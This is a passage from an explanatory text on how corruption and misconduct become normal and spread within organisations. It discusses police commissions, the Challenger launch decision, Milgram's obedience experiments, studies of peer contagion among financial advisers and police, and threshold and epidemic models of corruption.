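Anand thinks that a corrupt group also controls how newcomers interpret their doubts. Older members encourage them to blame their doubts on inexperience, and describe corrupt conduct as "loyal" or "with-it". If newcomers still hold back, the group makes pointed remarks, and if these fail, it insults or ignores them until they leave. Socialisation therefore reinforces the selection that Schneider described. If Ruth resigns in disgust, the office will be slightly more corrupt without her, and her replacement will face the same pressure.

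The same process can make people comfortable with conduct that is legal. In *Trusted to Deceive*, Jenkins and Delbridge (2017) studied a British company that answers telephone calls for other businesses. Its receptionists pretended to be in the client's own office. Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 48 of them, and 30 talked about lying as part of the job. They concluded that the receptionists had felt uneasy at first, but had learned to lie well and come to take pride and pleasure in it. The receptionists justified the lying as good customer service that hurt nobody. Jenkins and Delbridge did not follow recruits over time, so they relied on the receptionists' memories of how they had changed. The deception also seems fairly harmless, and people who will pretend to be in another building would not necessarily falsify a safety record.

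### The New York police

All three processes occurred in the New York City police department, which the Knapp Commission investigated for corruption in the early 1970s. The city set up the Commission after the *New York Times* published allegations from two officers, Frank Serpico and David Durk. In its final report of 1972, the Commission found corruption throughout the department, "indulged in to some degree by a sizable majority" of the force, according to the Village Voice's *The Knapp Connection* (1973).

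Most of these officers were not seeking large sums. Newburn (1999), in *Understanding and preventing police corruption*, cites the Commission's distinction between "meat eaters", who aggressively used their powers to make money, and "grass eaters", who accepted what came their way. A grass eater might take five, ten or twenty dollars from a building contractor or a tow-truck driver. The Commission thought the grass eaters were the main problem, because their numbers made corruption respectable. Taking the money also showed colleagues that an officer could be trusted, and officers who made a point of refusing it were never fully accepted.

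Illegal gambling businesses made regular payments, known as the "pad", to the plainclothes squads that enforced the gambling laws, and the officers divided the money each month. A new member of the squad got no share for about two months, while the others checked that he was reliable. They made up for this by paying him for two extra months after he left.

Patrick Murphy, the police commissioner who took over during the investigation, said that "corrupt police are made, not born", rejecting the department's usual explanation that a corrupt officer was a rotten apple in a clean barrel. The *Village Voice* article accepted that the problem lay in the department as a whole, but complained that the Commission had let off the people in charge. Investigators had found 69 reports from a federal drugs agency accusing particular officers of crimes that included murder and heroin dealing, and senior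 police had not acted on any of them. The Commission mentioned this near the end of its report and did not pursue who was responsible. The article's complaint is a fair objection to explanations of this kind in general. Normalisation may help explain why a patrolman took ten dollars, but it is a much poorer excuse for a commander who files away an accusation of murder.

Twenty years later a second inquiry, the Mollen Commission, reported in *Anatomy of Failure* (1994) that the organised bribery had gone, but that small groups of officers were robbing drug dealers or dealing drugs themselves. Most of the corrupt officers had started out "honest and idealistic". An officer who testified in disguise said that recruits learned at the police academy never to inform on a colleague. Another officer, Kevin Hembury, said his partner had disabled a motorcycle to punish its angry driver. The department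 blamed Hembury, who was new to the job, and he gave up 15 days' holiday rather than say who had done it. He later joined a gang of officers who raided drug dealers' premises almost daily to steal cash. Hembury had an obvious reason to blame police culture, but dozens of honest officers described the same rule of silence.

### People who know and say nothing

Serpico had told the Knapp Commission that he wanted a force in which "the dishonest officer fears the honest one". The Mollen Commission found that this had still not happened. One officer, Michael Dowd, had become a drug dealer and protected major drug operations. In dozens of interviews, police officers said that they would not openly report a colleague as corrupt as Dowd, though almost all of them would silently hope for his arrest. They had seen informers face retaliation. A captain who reported misconduct found his locker burned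 when he arrived at one new posting, and had his tyres slashed at another.

These officers do not fit easily into Ashforth and Anand's model, because they had not learned to think that corruption was acceptable. *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector* develops this point from 58 interviews, conducted from 2012 to 2019, with managers in Greek public bodies and in firms that dealt with them. Ashforth and Anand described corrupt groups as cut off from outsiders who might challenge their excuses, but in the Greek offices corruption was an open secret. Nearly all the managers called it wrong, yet only 2 of the first 53 had reported it to their superiors. Among the others, putting up with corruption had become normal, which the study calls second-order normalisation.

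The managers gave several reasons for their silence. Some thought corruption inevitable or did not want to get involved. Others believed that disciplinary councils would let offenders off, or that Greek culture would never change. A few had seen somebody speak up without success. One man objected when his co-workers falsified their attendance at seminars, and the whole organisation turned against him. Another informant reported forged documents, but their own manager then told the district attorney that there had been no forgery.

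The interviews can't show how common such tolerance is, because the researchers recruited only people who had seen corruption, mostly from evening classes at a business school. Some interviewees may also have hidden their own part in it. But if the study is right, exposing corruption may not be enough to end it. Ruth could refuse the money and stay late to visit every site on her list, but if she also kept quiet, the phone approvals would continue, and the office could point to her as proof that nobody was forced to take part.

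### Challenger

People can also come to accept a danger without excusing anything they believe to be wrong. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had mostly followed safety rules. She had begun her study believing that they had broken those rules to keep to their schedule.

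Hot gas was never supposed to damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, investigated the damage. They found in tests that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind the first, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. In 1985 gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second, and they found reasons to accept that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before, and every safe return looked like further evidence that the engineers had been right.

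The night before the launch, forecasters predicted temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings, and advised against launching below 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. When NASA's managers asked for evidence, the engineers could point to bad damage on that coldest flight, but a warm flight had also had damage, so the connection with temperature looked weak. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The official inquiry later compared all the earlier flights, which nobody had done that night, and found damage on all four flights at 17°C (63°F) or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

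In this case, as in Ruth's office, each decision became the standard for judging the next. But it was not corruption in the ordinary sense, because no one took a bribe or used their position for private gain, and the engineers discussed the damage openly in NASA's formal reviews. They did not need excuses because they thought they were doing careful engineering.

Vaughan's account may be too kind to some of the managers. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his superiors in writing six months before the launch that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The inquiry also criticised NASA's managers for not telling the officials who made the final decision that engineers had objected. Vaughan replies that NASA's procedures did not require them to. Even if she is right, the managers could still have considered whether those officials would want to know.

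### Do small steps lead to large ones?

The idea of a slippery slope, on which small wrongs lead to larger ones, is central to Ashforth and Anand's account of socialisation. Newburn, reviewing the research on police corruption, reports two versions from the philosopher John Kleinig. In the logical version, an officer who accepts a free coffee has already accepted the principle of private gain, and so has no grounds for refusing cash. The psychological version comes from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who described a "moral career" in which an officer revises his idea of himself a little at each stage. Many people give advice that assumes the slope is real. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Corrupt Institutions Corrupt Decent People* (2017) endorses a warning that small compromises may carry people who work under a norm-defying leader so far that the crucial decision is whether to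 take the job at all.

The Knapp Commission's findings give some reason to doubt that small payments reliably lead to large ones. Most officers in the force had taken small payments for years, yet few became "meat eaters", the commission's term for officers who aggressively sought out bribes. Sherman's account allows for this because officers can stop at any stage. Many did so by telling themselves that some kinds of money were clean and others dirty.

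Experiments have given conflicting answers. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues ran four studies in which people had several chances to cheat for money. Those whose opportunities grew gradually cheated more than those who were suddenly given a large one. They also justified their actions more often in the way Ruth's colleagues do, which seemed to explain part of the difference. Encouraging people to be cautious and avoid mistakes reduced the effect.

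In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues examined whether changes in the brain could help explain why lies grow with repetition. Each of 80 participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When participants could gain by misleading their partner, their exaggerations grew over the course of the experiment. When lying helped only the partner, they still lied, but the lies did not grow. Among participants who did the task in a brain scanner, the response to lying in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened with repetition, and a larger drop predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. This fits the idea that people get used to the discomfort of dishonesty. But the amygdala responds to many things, so a weaker signal is only indirect evidence that participants felt less discomfort.

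Nils Köbis and colleagues, however, found in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) that people were more likely to offer a severe bribe when they could do so straight away than when they could start with minor favours. Participants played the heads of companies competing for a contract, and could bribe the official who awarded it. The result held in all four experiments. Köbis and colleagues suggest that some people find one large lapse easier to justify than a series of small ones, because each small one requires them to be dishonest again.

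These results may be compatible, because the experiments tested different things. Welsh and colleagues increased the reward for cheating from round to round, as often happens in a career, whereas Köbis and colleagues kept the payoffs constant. Garrett and colleagues studied repeated lies, and had no condition in which a large opportunity came first. None of the experiments included what Ruth faces, a group of friendly colleagues who choose the order of the steps for her. It seems reasonable to conclude that small steps are one route into serious corruption, and that an organisation watching only for them will miss people who begin with a large bribe.

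### Obedience or belief?

Ruth's colleagues persuade her, but many employees do wrong because a superior tells them to. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, studied this kind of obedience in experiments in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for each mistake the man made in a memory test, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were not real. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although psychiatrists had predicted that only about one person in a thousand would.

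Milgram ran many versions of the experiment with widely varying results, so that figure does not describe obedience in general. An analysis of 21 versions and 740 people by Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry (2014) put the overall rate at about 44 per cent. In one version, somebody else pressed the switch while the volunteer only helped with the test, which resembles the division of labour at Anand's pharmacy, and 37 out of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. Only 4 out of 40 did so in another version, where two apparent fellow volunteers refused to continue. This suggests that even one or two colleagues who openly refuse can greatly reduce the number of others who go along.

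Milgram thought that the volunteers in his experiment stopped seeing themselves as responsible and became instruments of the experimenter. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the volunteers went on because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were contributing to valuable science. Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's prompts. Most of these appealed to the experiment, but the last was a direct order, telling the volunteer that he had no other choice. When Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's study in the 2000s, nobody who received that order continued.

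This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the experimenter gave the order only to people who had already resisted three milder prompts. Many of Milgram's volunteers also sweated, trembled and argued, which suggests they were not simply enthusiastic. Some may have continued because they suspected a trick. Perry and colleagues' 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's records found that people who fully believed the shocks were painful were more likely to stop. Still, Haslam and Reicher can explain why obedience fell sharply when fellow volunteers refused, since the participant then had someone else to side with. If they are right, a manager who wants staff to do something wrong will get further by persuading them that it is worthwhile than by giving orders. On this view, the Siemens manager who wanted to save jobs would have been easier to recruit than a man who was merely afraid of his boss.

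### Does the culture of a bank make its staff dishonest?

If members absorb a workplace's norms, they should behave worse when thinking about work than when thinking about home. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. Half, chosen at random, answered questions about their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, and the rest answered questions about their leisure. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, earning up to $200 depending on what they reported.

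Honest people would report winning about half the time. The bankers thinking about leisure reported 51.6 per cent, close enough to count as honest. Those thinking about work reported 58.2 per cent, as if they had lied about roughly one in six of the tosses they lost. The questions were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to the kind of person who goes into banking. The researchers found a similar pattern among 80 employees of other banks, but no such effect among 133 people in other industries. They concluded that something in the norms of the bankers' work made dishonesty more acceptable to them, not that the bankers were dishonest people.

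Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment at two other banks for *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), testing 148 employees in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia-Pacific region. Thinking about work did not make people significantly more dishonest at either bank. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that banks' cultures differ, and that the original result did not hold for bankers in general.

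Cohn and colleagues replied that the banks that took part might not be typical. Most of the banks Rahwan's team approached refused, and a bank that suspects it has a problem with honesty has good reason to refuse. This is plausible, but the bank in the original study had also agreed to take part, and the effect still appeared there. The second bank in the replication also supplied nearly five times as many people as the first study's main sample, so the original difference may have been partly chance. Cohn and colleagues had warned in 2014 that their results did not show that the banking industry as a whole had a dishonest culture.

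Neither team tested everything that Ashforth and Anand describe. Answering a few questions about work is a weak substitute for spending years among colleagues who cheat, and the bankers tossed their coins alone, with no colleagues to impress. Researchers can learn more by following people as their colleagues change, and a few have done so.

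## Does misconduct spread between colleagues, and when does it take over?

A peer effect, or contagion, is the causal influence of colleagues' conduct on a person's own. Ashforth and Anand's account of normalisation relies on it. Ruth, for example, would probably have visited every house on her list if the other inspectors had. Offices that contain one cheat tend to contain several, but this could happen even if colleagues had no influence on each other.

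### Why similar conduct proves little

Suppose five advisers at one branch of a financial firm have cheated their clients, while nobody at another branch has. The five may have learned from each other. They may instead have been dishonest already and chosen to work together, a possibility suggested by Egan and colleagues' finding that advisers with misconduct records join firms whose staff also have them. Or the five may share a manager who ignores complaints, a bonus scheme that rewards unnecessary trades, and elderly clients who don't check their statements.

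If two colleagues start cheating in the same year, a researcher also can't easily tell whether one influenced the other, or which one did. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because it is like watching a person and their reflection move together without knowing how mirrors work.

A convincing study therefore needs people whose colleagues change for reasons unrelated to their own honesty, and a record of how the new colleagues behaved before they met.

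### Financial advisers after a merger

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses mergers between American financial advisory firms to test whether misconduct spreads between colleagues. In the paper's example, a firm with branches in Atlanta and Boston buys another firm with branches in the same cities. The advisers at the acquired firm's Atlanta branch have a history of misconduct, and everyone else at both firms has a clean record. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta advisers share an office with the offenders, while its Boston advisers share one with new colleagues who have clean records. If the buyer's Atlanta advisers then commit more misconduct than its Boston advisers, the firm's bonus scheme and its reasons for merging can't explain the difference, because both groups work for the same firm.

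Dimmock and colleagues found that financial advisers were 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct if the colleagues they met through a merger had a history of it. The offences were mostly ones that clients complain about, such as trading without permission or recommending unsuitable investments, and the researchers counted only substantiated complaints.

Branches of the same firm can still differ, for instance if the Atlanta office has a lax supervisor. In an earlier draft, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) tested several such explanations. The effect hardly changed when they left supervisors out, and it remained when they compared only branches of one firm in the same county. They also ran 5,000 simulations that reassigned advisers to branches at random, and none produced an effect as large as the real one. They found some evidence that larger branches influenced smaller ones more than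 the reverse, and that advisers had more influence on colleagues of a similar age or the same ethnicity.

The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. In the draft, only 1.8 per cent of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so a 37 per cent rise means less than one extra offender per hundred advisers. The effect is also compatible with the overall fall in misconduct after mergers, which *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger* attributes largely to offenders leaving, because the offenders who stay can still influence their colleagues.

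### Police officers in London and Dallas

Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart (2019) looked for peer effects on misconduct among about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014. They counted people as peers if they had the same line manager, and used the changes in peers when officers moved between groups. A 10 per cent increase in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's own later misconduct by 8 per cent. However, officers were not transferred at random. If managers tended to put difficult officers in the same team, the reliability of the estimate depends on how well their statistical method removed such patterns.

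In *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, Simpson and Kirk (2022) expected to find something similar in Dallas. They used records of 1,165,136 emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had answered calls together each day. They then asked whether officers were more likely to commit an offence after working with colleagues who had committed one. To allow for forgetting, they reduced the weight of each shared call by 5 per cent a day.

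Simpson and Kirk found no evidence that working with offending colleagues made police officers more likely to commit misconduct. Each additional call with such a colleague was associated with a 19 per cent lower risk, but the estimate was so imprecise that chance could easily explain it, and the true effect could be a small increase. Working with well-behaved colleagues did not seem to protect officers either. An officer's own disciplinary record and work in very poor neighbourhoods were better predictors of misconduct. Simpson and Kirk concluded that explanations based on individual officers deserve more credit than they usually get, but warned that some officers may have had jobs with more opportunities for misconduct.

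The two studies measured different relationships. A line manager's team may work together for months, whereas two Dallas officers might meet at a burglary and not see each other again for weeks. Simpson and Kirk suggest that officers may learn from friends and others they choose to spend time with, rather than from officers dispatched to the same call.

The offences in Dallas were also mostly trivial. Of the 2,703 that Simpson and Kirk counted between 2010 and 2014, all but 51 were administrative, and the most common included breaking the rules on sick leave and second jobs. Officers are unlikely to pick up offences like these by watching a colleague question a witness. The records included only offences that the department had punished, so they would also miss any that officers had successfully hidden for one another.

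If misconduct spreads between police officers, dismissing a persistent offender also prevents some of the offences that other officers would otherwise have committed. According to Simpson and Kirk, Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan calculated in 2021 that removing persistent offenders would have only modest effects. Michael Sierra-Arévalo and Andrew Papachristos then reworked the calculation, assuming that misconduct spreads through police networks, and found notable reductions.

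### Training officers

Another study of Dallas supports the idea that the kind of relationship matters. After the police academy, recruits spend six months on patrol with experienced officers who train and assess them. Recruits can't choose their trainers, and within each division the department pairs them without regard to how the recruits performed at the academy. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023) could therefore treat the pairings as close to random in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*.

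They compared how often trainers had used force, allowing for the neighbourhoods they worked in and the calls they answered. A trainer one standard deviation above the average had been more than twice as likely to use force. Recruits assigned to such a trainer were 12 per cent more likely to use force after their training, and the difference lasted at least two and a half years. This happened even when recruits had not seen their trainer use force. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* gives a range of 14 to 18 per cent for the published version of the study, and adds that the first trainer accounted for almost all of the effect.

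Force is not necessarily misconduct, because police officers sometimes have to use it. But recruits with forceful trainers also made more minor arrests that never led to a prosecution, while their serious arrests did not increase. This suggests that they learned to use force where other officers would have managed without it.

Frake and Harmon (2023), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, followed Chicago police officers for much longer, using records from 1980 to 2017. Chicago uses a lottery to decide when applicants enter training, so recruits have little control over whom they train with. Officers who encountered a culture of misconduct during training received more complaints from the public throughout their careers. When some of them became sergeants, the officers under them also received more complaints, especially those who were new to the job or had met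 a similar culture in their own training.

If Frake and Harmon are right, a department could reform its academy and still have sergeants who learned the old habits twenty years earlier. Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since officers who make more arrests tend to attract more complaints. But the lottery makes it less likely that the officers differed from the start.

### When a colleague gets hurt

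People can also affect their colleagues' conduct without setting an example. Holz, Rivera and Ba, in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, studied Chicago officers who had attended the academy together and then worked in different districts. When a suspect injured one of them, the others became 7 per cent more likely to use force in the following week and 10 per cent more likely to injure someone. Complaints about false arrests and improper searches rose by nearly 11 per cent. The increase in force was more than twice as large among former classmates of the same race as the injured officer.

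Holz and colleagues attribute this to emotion rather than learning. If the officers had learned that their work was more dangerous than they thought, the change should have lasted, but it disappeared within about two weeks. The change did not make them significantly safer either. They also examined over 14,000 incidents in which an officer used force without getting hurt, and found no sign that the officer's former classmates copied it.

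This last result is consistent with the evidence about training officers. A recruit spends weeks in a car with a trainer, whereas officers in another district may never hear that a former classmate has pushed someone against a wall and are much more likely to hear that he is in hospital. Because an injury set off the change, the study provides little evidence about whether misconduct spreads, but it does show that some increases in misconduct that look like imitation could have another cause.

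On the whole, these studies make it likely that misconduct spreads between people who work closely together, particularly when one of them is new. They give little reason to think that it spreads through every brief contact.

### Lying in pairs

In a laboratory, researchers can pair strangers at random, so the dishonest ones can't seek each other out. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi did this in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported a number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros, and otherwise they got nothing.

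Honest pairs would have matched in about 17 per cent of rounds, but the pairs in the experiment reported a match in about 82 per cent. People who rolled and reported both numbers by themselves reported a match in about 55 per cent, so having a partner seems to have made people more dishonest. Weisel and Shalvi think that people value cooperation as well as honesty, and often choose cooperation when they can't have both. Kindness does not fully explain the lying, because pairs reported a match in only about 42 per cent of rounds when lies benefited only the other player.

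Margarita Leib and colleagues combined results from 10,923 participants in *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021). People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the games went on. They lied less when their lies harmed a third party, and less in field studies than in laboratories.

In a die-rolling game, neither player can profit without the other, as when two employees must both sign a false expenses claim. We can learn less from the game about an employee who merely notices that others are cheating. Most cheating at work also harms somebody, which, if Leib and colleagues are right, should discourage it.

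### From spreading to taking over

Misconduct can spread without taking over. In an article excerpted in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*, Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct by a financial adviser leads to another 0.59 cases through peer effects. A hundred cases with other causes would therefore become about 159, which is a serious increase but far from corrupting the whole industry. The London figure similarly implies that the effect shrinks at each step, with a rise of 10 per cent leading to one of 8 per cent, and that to one of 6.4 per cent.

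But these figures are averages, and an average can hide a tipping point, the share of wrongdoers beyond which wrongdoing spreads by itself. In an office of a hundred people, the first cheat may have almost no influence, while the fiftieth may persuade several colleagues that everyone cheats.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behaviour can depend on one person. His example was a riot, but the argument applies equally well to padding expenses. Suppose an office has 100 employees, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must be padding their expenses before that employee will too. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

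The employee with a threshold of 0 pads her expenses whatever anyone else does. The employee with a threshold of 1 sees her do it and joins in. Two offenders are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are padding their expenses.

Now suppose the employee with a threshold of 1 is slightly more scrupulous and has a threshold of 2. The first employee still pads her expenses, but everyone else needs to see at least two offenders before joining in, so the office has one offender instead of 100.

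| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| **Average threshold** | 49.50 | 49.51 |
| **Employees who end up padding expenses** | 100 | 1 |

Ninety-nine of the hundred employees in one office have exact counterparts in the other. Yet an investigator who visited both would probably conclude that the first had hired a hundred crooks and the second had hired ninety-nine honest people and one crook. We therefore can't tell how honest people are just from how many of them cheat.

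The process can also run in reverse. If the first office dismissed the employee who started the padding and replaced her with someone who would never cheat, the employee with a threshold of 99 would see only 98 offenders and stop. The employee with a threshold of 98 would then see only 97 and stop too, and so on until nobody was padding. This assumes that people stop as readily as they start, but the duplicate claims at Anand's pharmacy outlasted the official who began them.

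Few real offices have thresholds spaced so evenly, and employees rarely know how many of their colleagues are cheating. They guess from the handful they know well, so cheating may take over an office because people overestimate how common it is. Granovetter's example shows that a very small difference between two groups can explain a very large difference in how they behave, but it doesn't show that offices are usually this fragile.

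### The same staff, honest or corrupt

An office can have a tipping point even if all its employees are exactly alike. This happens when having more honest colleagues makes honesty more advantageous. In an honest office, a cheat risks being reported and losing friends. In a corrupt one, he is unlikely to be reported, and a person who refuses to join in may lose friends instead, like the New York officers who would not take money.

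Suppose a cheat gains £40 a month by padding his expenses, and that each honest colleague costs him £1 a month on average, because that colleague might report him.

| Honest colleagues | Gain from padding | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | £40 | £90 | £50 loss |
| 50 | £40 | £50 | £10 loss |
| 30 | £40 | £30 | £10 gain |
| 5 | £40 | £5 | £35 gain |

Cheating loses money for an employee with more than 40 honest colleagues, and pays for one with fewer. As people switch to whichever pays better, an office of 100 will tend to end up with either no cheats or only cheats, and the tipping point is at about 60 cheats. Both outcomes are stable because anyone who switched alone would lose money. In the corrupt office, a cheat who reformed would give up £40 a month and have no honest colleagues to work with.

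Which of these happens depends on where the office starts. If half the staff were cheating when the rules came into force, cheating would die out, but if 70 per cent were, it would take over. The people, the pay and the penalties could be the same in both cases. Jens Andvig and Karl Moene made this argument about officials in *How Corruption May Corrupt* (1990). They pointed out that a corrupt official has less to fear when corruption is common, since the superior who catches him may well accept a bribe too. (A later section discusses what this means for reform.)

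In *The Epidemics of Corruption*, Blanchard, Krueger and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically by modelling corruption as an epidemic. In their model, a few corrupt people usually have little effect, but a person with more than a certain number of corrupt friends is very likely to become corrupt. With an ordinary disease, by contrast, one infected person may be enough to start an outbreak.

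People in the model can also become corrupt because they see that corruption is common in society as a whole, and honest people fight back. If *b* is the share of people who are corrupt, an honest person becomes corrupt for this reason with probability *βb²* in each period, and a corrupt person becomes honest with probability *γ(1 − b)*. Leaving friends aside, the expected change in *b* is the number of people who become corrupt minus the number who reform, as a share of the population:

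*(1 − b) × βb² − b × γ(1 − b) = b(1 − b)(βb − γ)*

This is negative when *b* is below *γ/β* and positive when *b* is above it. In several of their simulations, Blanchard and colleagues set *β* at 0.08 and *γ* at 0.04, so the tipping point is a half. Corruption should then die out if 40 per cent of people are corrupt, but spread to nearly everyone if 60 per cent are.

Friends can lower this tipping point, especially where a person's friends are also friends with each other. A small circle can become corrupt together and then spread corruption to the next circle. This may help explain why a police squad, whose members work and socialise together, can become corrupt even when most of the force is not. But Blanchard and colleagues chose their numbers to explore what could happen, rather than estimating them from a real society.

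### A simulated company

Pinto and colleagues, who defined the organisation of corrupt individuals, doubted that any fixed percentage could mark its threshold. Pinto later worked with Nekovee to look for critical values in *Modelling the Impact of Organizational Structure and Whistle-Blowers on Intra-Organizational Corruption Contagion* (2017). They used a computer simulation of organisations of roughly 1,000 people, in which each person has contact only with their boss and direct subordinates.

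The simulation starts with one corrupt person and follows these rules at every step:

- Each corrupt person tries to corrupt every innocent person they have contact with.
- Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, which is the same for everyone.
- A corrupt person whose attempt fails may become innocent again. In the comparison of different structures, this always happens.
- A corrupt person who approaches a whistle-blower loses their job, and an innocent person replaces them.

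Nekovee and Pinto ran the simulation without whistle-blowers on three structures, from a flat one where each manager has ten subordinates to a tall one where each has three.

| Structure | Subordinates per manager | Levels | Chance of success above which corruption spreads | Share corrupt at the end, once it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 10 | 4 | about 32% | about 58% |
| **Medium** | 4 | 6 | about 38% | about 78% |
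| **Tall** | 3 | 7 | about 42% | about 65% |

Corruption took hold most easily in the flat organisation, probably because a corrupt manager there can try to corrupt ten people. But it reached fewer people in the end. Nekovee and Pinto suggest this is because the branches are more isolated from each other. They had no firm explanation for why the medium structure did worst.

Corruption that started at the bottom also spread more slowly and reached fewer people than corruption that started higher up. Nekovee and Pinto therefore recommend that companies test senior applicants for honesty more carefully than junior ones, and observe that companies usually do the opposite.

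Nekovee and Pinto then added randomly chosen whistle-blowers to the medium structure. When fewer than 5 per cent of the staff were whistle-blowers, they made almost no difference. Above 5 per cent, corruption needed a higher chance of success to spread. With that chance fixed at 60 per cent, the number of corrupt people fell gradually as the share of whistle-blowers rose, then dropped sharply when that share reached about a quarter of the staff. Nekovee and Pinto suggest 5 per cent as a realistic minimum for companies to aim for.

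These percentages depend on the rules of the simulation, so a company should not take them as targets. In the simulation, colleagues who share a boss have no contact with each other, so Ruth's fellow inspectors could not have corrupted her. Yet among financial advisers, colleagues rather than supervisors seemed to account for the effect. The simulation also makes a boss no more persuasive than a subordinate, which is hard to believe after Chicago and Dallas. Nekovee and Pinto left out friendships because they are difficult to map, and different assumptions about them could produce very different results. Blanchard and colleagues, whose model includes friendships, argue that strongly hierarchical societies are more vulnerable to corruption than democracies, but in Nekovee and Pinto's simulation the flattest organisation was the easiest to corrupt.

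The simulation's most important assumption is that whistle-blowing always works. Whistle-blowers report every approach, their superiors believe them, and the offender is gone by the next step. Nobody retaliates, and no whistle-blower gives up or joins in. Nekovee and Pinto acknowledge that real whistle-blowing is never this simple or effective. If managers ignored most reports, an organisation would need far more whistle-blowers to get the same protection, and it would probably have fewer, because people who see a report fail are less likely to make one. Even 5 per cent may be hard to reach, since hardly any of the Greek managers who had seen corruption at work had reported it.

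## Does a good cause protect an organisation or expose it?

Caring about an organisation's cause can give staff a reason to report wrongdoing in it, but also a reason to keep quiet. Suppose Leila works for a charity that gives meals to schoolchildren, and she finds out that her manager told donors it served 50,000 meals last year, when it served 40,000. Because she cares about the children, she has a reason to speak up, since donors may have paid for 10,000 meals that no child ate. But she may also keep quiet for the children's sake, since a scandal could drive the donors away and leave the children with nothing.

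Her dilemma suggests two hypotheses about organisations with a moral mission. One is that the mission protects the organisation, because it attracts conscientious people and gives them a reason to resist when a colleague suggests cutting corners. The other is that the mission makes the organisation more vulnerable, because it gives people excuses for wrongdoing, makes them less watchful of colleagues they admire, and lets them treat critics as disloyal to the cause. Both could be true if a mission discourages some kinds of wrongdoing and encourages others.

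### Framing a guilty man

A detective is certain that a man committed several rapes, but the only witness is too frightened to testify. The detective hides a victim's earring in the man's flat and swears in court he found it there. He earns nothing extra for this and risks prison. This is noble-cause corruption, or wrongdoing for an end the wrongdoer believes to be good. The philosopher Edwin Delattre coined the term in 1989, out of concern about police officers who used force to get confessions.

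The building inspectors' excuses in Ruth's office mostly make corruption easier to live with. The detective, by contrast, acts because of his good cause, and the more he cares about victims, the stronger his reason to act. John Crank and Michael Caldero argue in *Police Ethics* that some of the best officers are often the most susceptible to this kind of corruption.

An officer who breaks the rules may do more harm than he expects, even if the suspect is guilty. Police in the Australian state of Victoria secretly used Nicola Gobbo, a lawyer popular with organised-crime figures, to inform on them. A royal commission blamed a culture in which the ends justified the means. Her informing put the convictions of more than 1,000 people at risk, and courts have since overturned some.

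The suspect may also be innocent. Suppose that over his career the detective feels certain about 100 suspects whom he can't convict honestly. He thinks he is right about 99 of them, but he is right about only 80. Suppose also that he considers jailing one innocent person as bad as letting ten guilty people go free. The last column of the table adds 1 point for each guilty person he jails and subtracts 10 for each innocent one.

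| | Guilty people jailed | Innocent people jailed | Score by his own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What he expects if he fabricates evidence** | 99 | 1 | +89 |
| **What happens if he fabricates evidence** | 80 | 20 | −120 |
| **What happens if he never does** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By his own values, the detective should fabricate evidence only if he is right at least 91 times in 100. He probably won't discover that he falls short, because he wants to close his cases and every conviction looks like proof that he was right. If he can't tell the 80 cases he gets right from the 20 he gets wrong, he will do better by following a rule against fabricating evidence than by judging each case for himself.

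### A rule for people with biased judgement

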